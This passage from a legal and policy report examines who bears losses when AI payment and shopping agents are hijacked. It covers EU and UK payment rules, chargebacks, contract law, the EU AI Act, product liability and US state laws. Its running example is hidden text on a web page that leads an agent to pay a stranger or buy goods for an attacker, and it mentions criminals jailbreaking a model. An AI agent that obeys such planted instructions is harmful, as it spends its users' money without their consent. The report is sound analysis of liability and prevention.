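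The agreed text, published by the Council of the EU (2026), accepts that fraudsters can manipulate a customer's consent and that refunds must now cover more than unauthorised payments. It rejects refunds for every fraud as too expensive for banks and likely to make customers less careful. The main new refund covers consumers deceived by somebody posing as their bank. Losses caused by hidden text on an unrelated web page would not qualify. If the text imitated a message from the bank, a court would have to decide whether deceiving an AI agent counts as deceiving the consumer.

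The text also gives more guidance on gross negligence, which means a "significant degree of carelessness". Relevant facts include how new and complex the fraud was and whether the bank gave clear, specific warnings. A customer whose agent was hijacked by an unfamiliar method might not be found grossly negligent, unless the bank had told them not to give an agent their log-in.

### The transfer under UK law

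Britain's *Payment Services Regulations 2017* came from the same EU directive and have the same consent requirement. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, gives the example of a user who allows an agent to spend £100 a month without approving any particular purchase. It is then hard to say which payments are unauthorised. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* makes a similar point about an agent told to pay every invoice that matches an approved order. The payment depends on how the system interprets standing instructions, and nobody reviews it before it is sent.

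The 2,000 payment in the example is an easier case than either, because an instruction to pay bills can't reasonably be read to cover paying a stranger who sent no bill. The customer still faces the argument about gross negligence.

Britain also makes banks reimburse victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal persuades someone to send a bank transfer. Since October 2024 the sending bank has had to repay most consumers, up to £85,000, and the receiving bank contributes half. The sending bank may deduct up to £100. Freshfields (2026) suggests that regulators might use this as a model for fraud involving agents, on which there is no guidance. The existing rule fits the example badly because it requires the criminal to have deceived the consumer, and the customer here never saw the hidden text. A bank could therefore refuse a refund under the ordinary rule by arguing that the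 payment was authorised, and under the scam rule by arguing that nobody deceived the customer.

The UK Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Philipp v Barclays Bank* may help some customers. The court said that a bank should not carry out an instruction from a customer's human agent without first checking the agent's authority if it has reasonable grounds to think the agent is defrauding the customer. A judge could extend this to software agents, but a bank that doesn't know an agent is using the account has little reason to check.

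The UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) acknowledges that the 2017 regulations predate AI, and asks whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability need to change. The consultation closed on 6 October, according to Buckingham Capital Consulting's *FCA regulatory priorities for payment firms 2026*. The 2017 regulations apply until legislation changes them.

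### Merchants and chargebacks

When an agent pays by card, the dispute usually involves a shop as well as a bank. Suppose the hidden text makes the agent buy a £900 camera from an honest shop and send it to the attacker. When the cardholder disputes the charge, the card's issuing bank reverses it through the card network, and the shop's bank takes the £900 back from the shop, a process called a chargeback. The shop can contest the chargeback with evidence that the purchase was genuine, but if it loses, it has neither the camera nor the money and usually owes a fee.

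Card networks' rules give shops some protection. If the card's issuer confirmed the buyer's identity during an online purchase, the issuer usually bears the loss from fraud. The rule is harder to apply when an agent completes the identity check itself, because the issuer has confirmed the identity of someone who took no part in the check.

Suresh, writing for the payment company Worldpay in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, says that Visa, Mastercard and American Express all have frameworks for purchases by agents, but that it is still mostly undecided who bears a disputed loss. In April 2026, American Express became the first card network to launch purchase protection for agents' orders, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*.

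US credit card law may protect cardholders less than a chargeback does. Goodwin explains that a charge is authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct leads others to believe that someone may act for the cardholder, so it arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. The cardholder can still dispute a charge for goods they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed.

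Chargeflow advises shops to keep a signed record of consent for each order an agent places and to mark the order as an agent's. Mastercard has a system that helps with this by linking a specific agent to the customer's account and permissions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Such records would help a shop prove that the user had appointed the agent, but not that the user wanted what the agent bought.

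### When an agent's purchase binds its user

A user who simply regrets what their agent bought can't usually escape the contract by saying that software made the choice. Almost every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which recognises contracts made by "electronic agents" even if no person reviewed the terms. Federal law also recognises them, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. English law has no equivalent statute, but its courts generally ask how the parties' conduct would look to a reasonable person. An order from a customer's account with a valid card looks to an honest shop like the customer's own.

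A Singapore case shows how far courts may hold people to contracts made through their software. In 2017 a fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine caused automated programs to trade at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and the company that had profited sued. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld the contracts because the programmer of that company's software had not known that other traders were making a mistake. The court looked to the programmer's knowledge because the programs always responded to the same input in the same way. An AI agent's programmer may have no idea what it will buy, so their knowledge is a poorer guide to whether a contract should stand.

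A seller who planted the instructions cannot enforce the sale, because the seller obtained it by fraud. If a third party planted them and the shop was honest, the court has to decide which of two innocent people pays. In 2024 the UN's trade law commission adopted a model law on automated contracts, which has no force until a country enacts it. Under the model law, a business could not rely on an action by the other side's system if it knew or should have known that the other side could not reasonably have expected that action. A shop would probably lose if a household's system ordered 400 kettles, but would probably win if it ordered a single camera.

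Consumers in the EU and UK can cancel most online purchases from a business within 14 days without giving a reason. This remedy costs them little if an agent orders the wrong kettle. The right to cancel doesn't cover travel tickets for a specific date, and a customer can't return a camera that an attacker has.

Britain's competition authority confirmed in March 2026 that existing consumer law applies to transactions by agents, The Payments Association reports. However, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons says there is no guidance on who is responsible if an agent orders too much or pays the wrong merchant. The firm recommends that contracts define when an agent acts for the consumer and how the parties share losses.

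### Duties of developers and operators

A developer trains the model, and an operator runs the agent that customers use. The same company may do both. An operator that stores customers' emails or card details on its servers has the same duties to secure them and report breaches as any other company.

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document how they built them. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice lists help with cyberattacks as one of these risks. Releasing a model's weights does not exempt its developer from these additional duties. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

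The Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, and an ordinary shopping agent is not on the high-risk list. The Act also gives victims no right to compensation. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

The revised Product Liability Directive gives victims more help. It treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was at fault. Courts can presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. A company can't reduce its liability by showing that a criminal exploited the defect.

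But the directive covers only certain kinds of damage, including injury, damage to property and the loss of personal files. If a hijacked agent deletes a family's photographs, the family may have a claim for the cost of restoring them, but the directive does not cover purely financial losses, such as €2,000 the agent sends to a stranger.

A victim can also sue the developer for negligence, but must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and caused the loss. This is difficult for someone whose records were stolen by a criminal using the developer's model. English courts rarely compensate strangers for purely financial loss, or hold one person responsible for another's deliberate crime. Many American courts apply similar limits. A customer whose agent is hijacked has a better claim against the operator, because they have a contract with it. In Britain,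 a company that provides a service to consumers must use reasonable care, and it can't remove that duty in its terms.

In the United States, several states have passed relevant laws:

- **California** has since January 2026 barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still deny that they were negligent or that the harm was foreseeable. A second California law requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days. It concentrates on catastrophes, such as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in damage, so the card thefts fall far below its threshold.
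- **New York** has passed a similar safety law, due to take effect in January 2027, with 72 hours to report an incident.
- **Texas** prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intention of encouraging crime. This would cover a chatbot built for criminals, but probably not a general model that criminals misuse.

### Should developers pay for criminal misuse?

One argument for making developers liable is that they are sometimes the only ones who can see an attack while it is happening. Suppose a check that costs a developer £1 million a year would prevent £5 million of thefts. If the victims bear all the losses, the developer has little financial reason to pay for the check. Liability would change that, and it would give victims somebody to sue when the thief is anonymous or has no money.

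The opposing argument is that a developer often can't distinguish an intruder from a professional tester. If every mistake could lead to a lawsuit, developers would probably refuse more security work, including repairs that would have protected the victims. Criminals could then switch to an open-weight model from a developer outside the jurisdiction of the victims' courts. The most careful developers might pay the most in damages, because their monitoring produces the evidence against them.

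The blame would also be hard to divide. BabidiGhost relied on DeepSeek's model, Nous Research's software, a company that supplied access to the model, and a jailbreak from other criminals. But the Flemish municipalities' supplier could have prevented the theft of their files with ordinary security, and it would have less reason to improve its security if DeepSeek had to pay for the whole loss.

Liability for unreasonable conduct avoids some of these problems. A developer would have to pay for losses it could have prevented if it ignored repeated reports about an account or sold access without any monitoring, but not if it missed a well-disguised attack. Victims would still find it difficult to prove their claims because they rarely know which model a thief used. Courts would therefore need the power to order developers to disclose their records.

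The case for liability is stronger when an operator's own agent is hijacked. The operator invited the customer to trust it with money, and it decides whether the agent can pay someone new without asking. In the example of the 2,000, the fairest arrangement may be the one EU law already applies to licensed payment services, where the bank refunds the customer and then recovers the money from the operator if the operator was responsible. The customer would not have to prove how the hijacking worked, and the operator would have a financial reason to prevent further hijackings.
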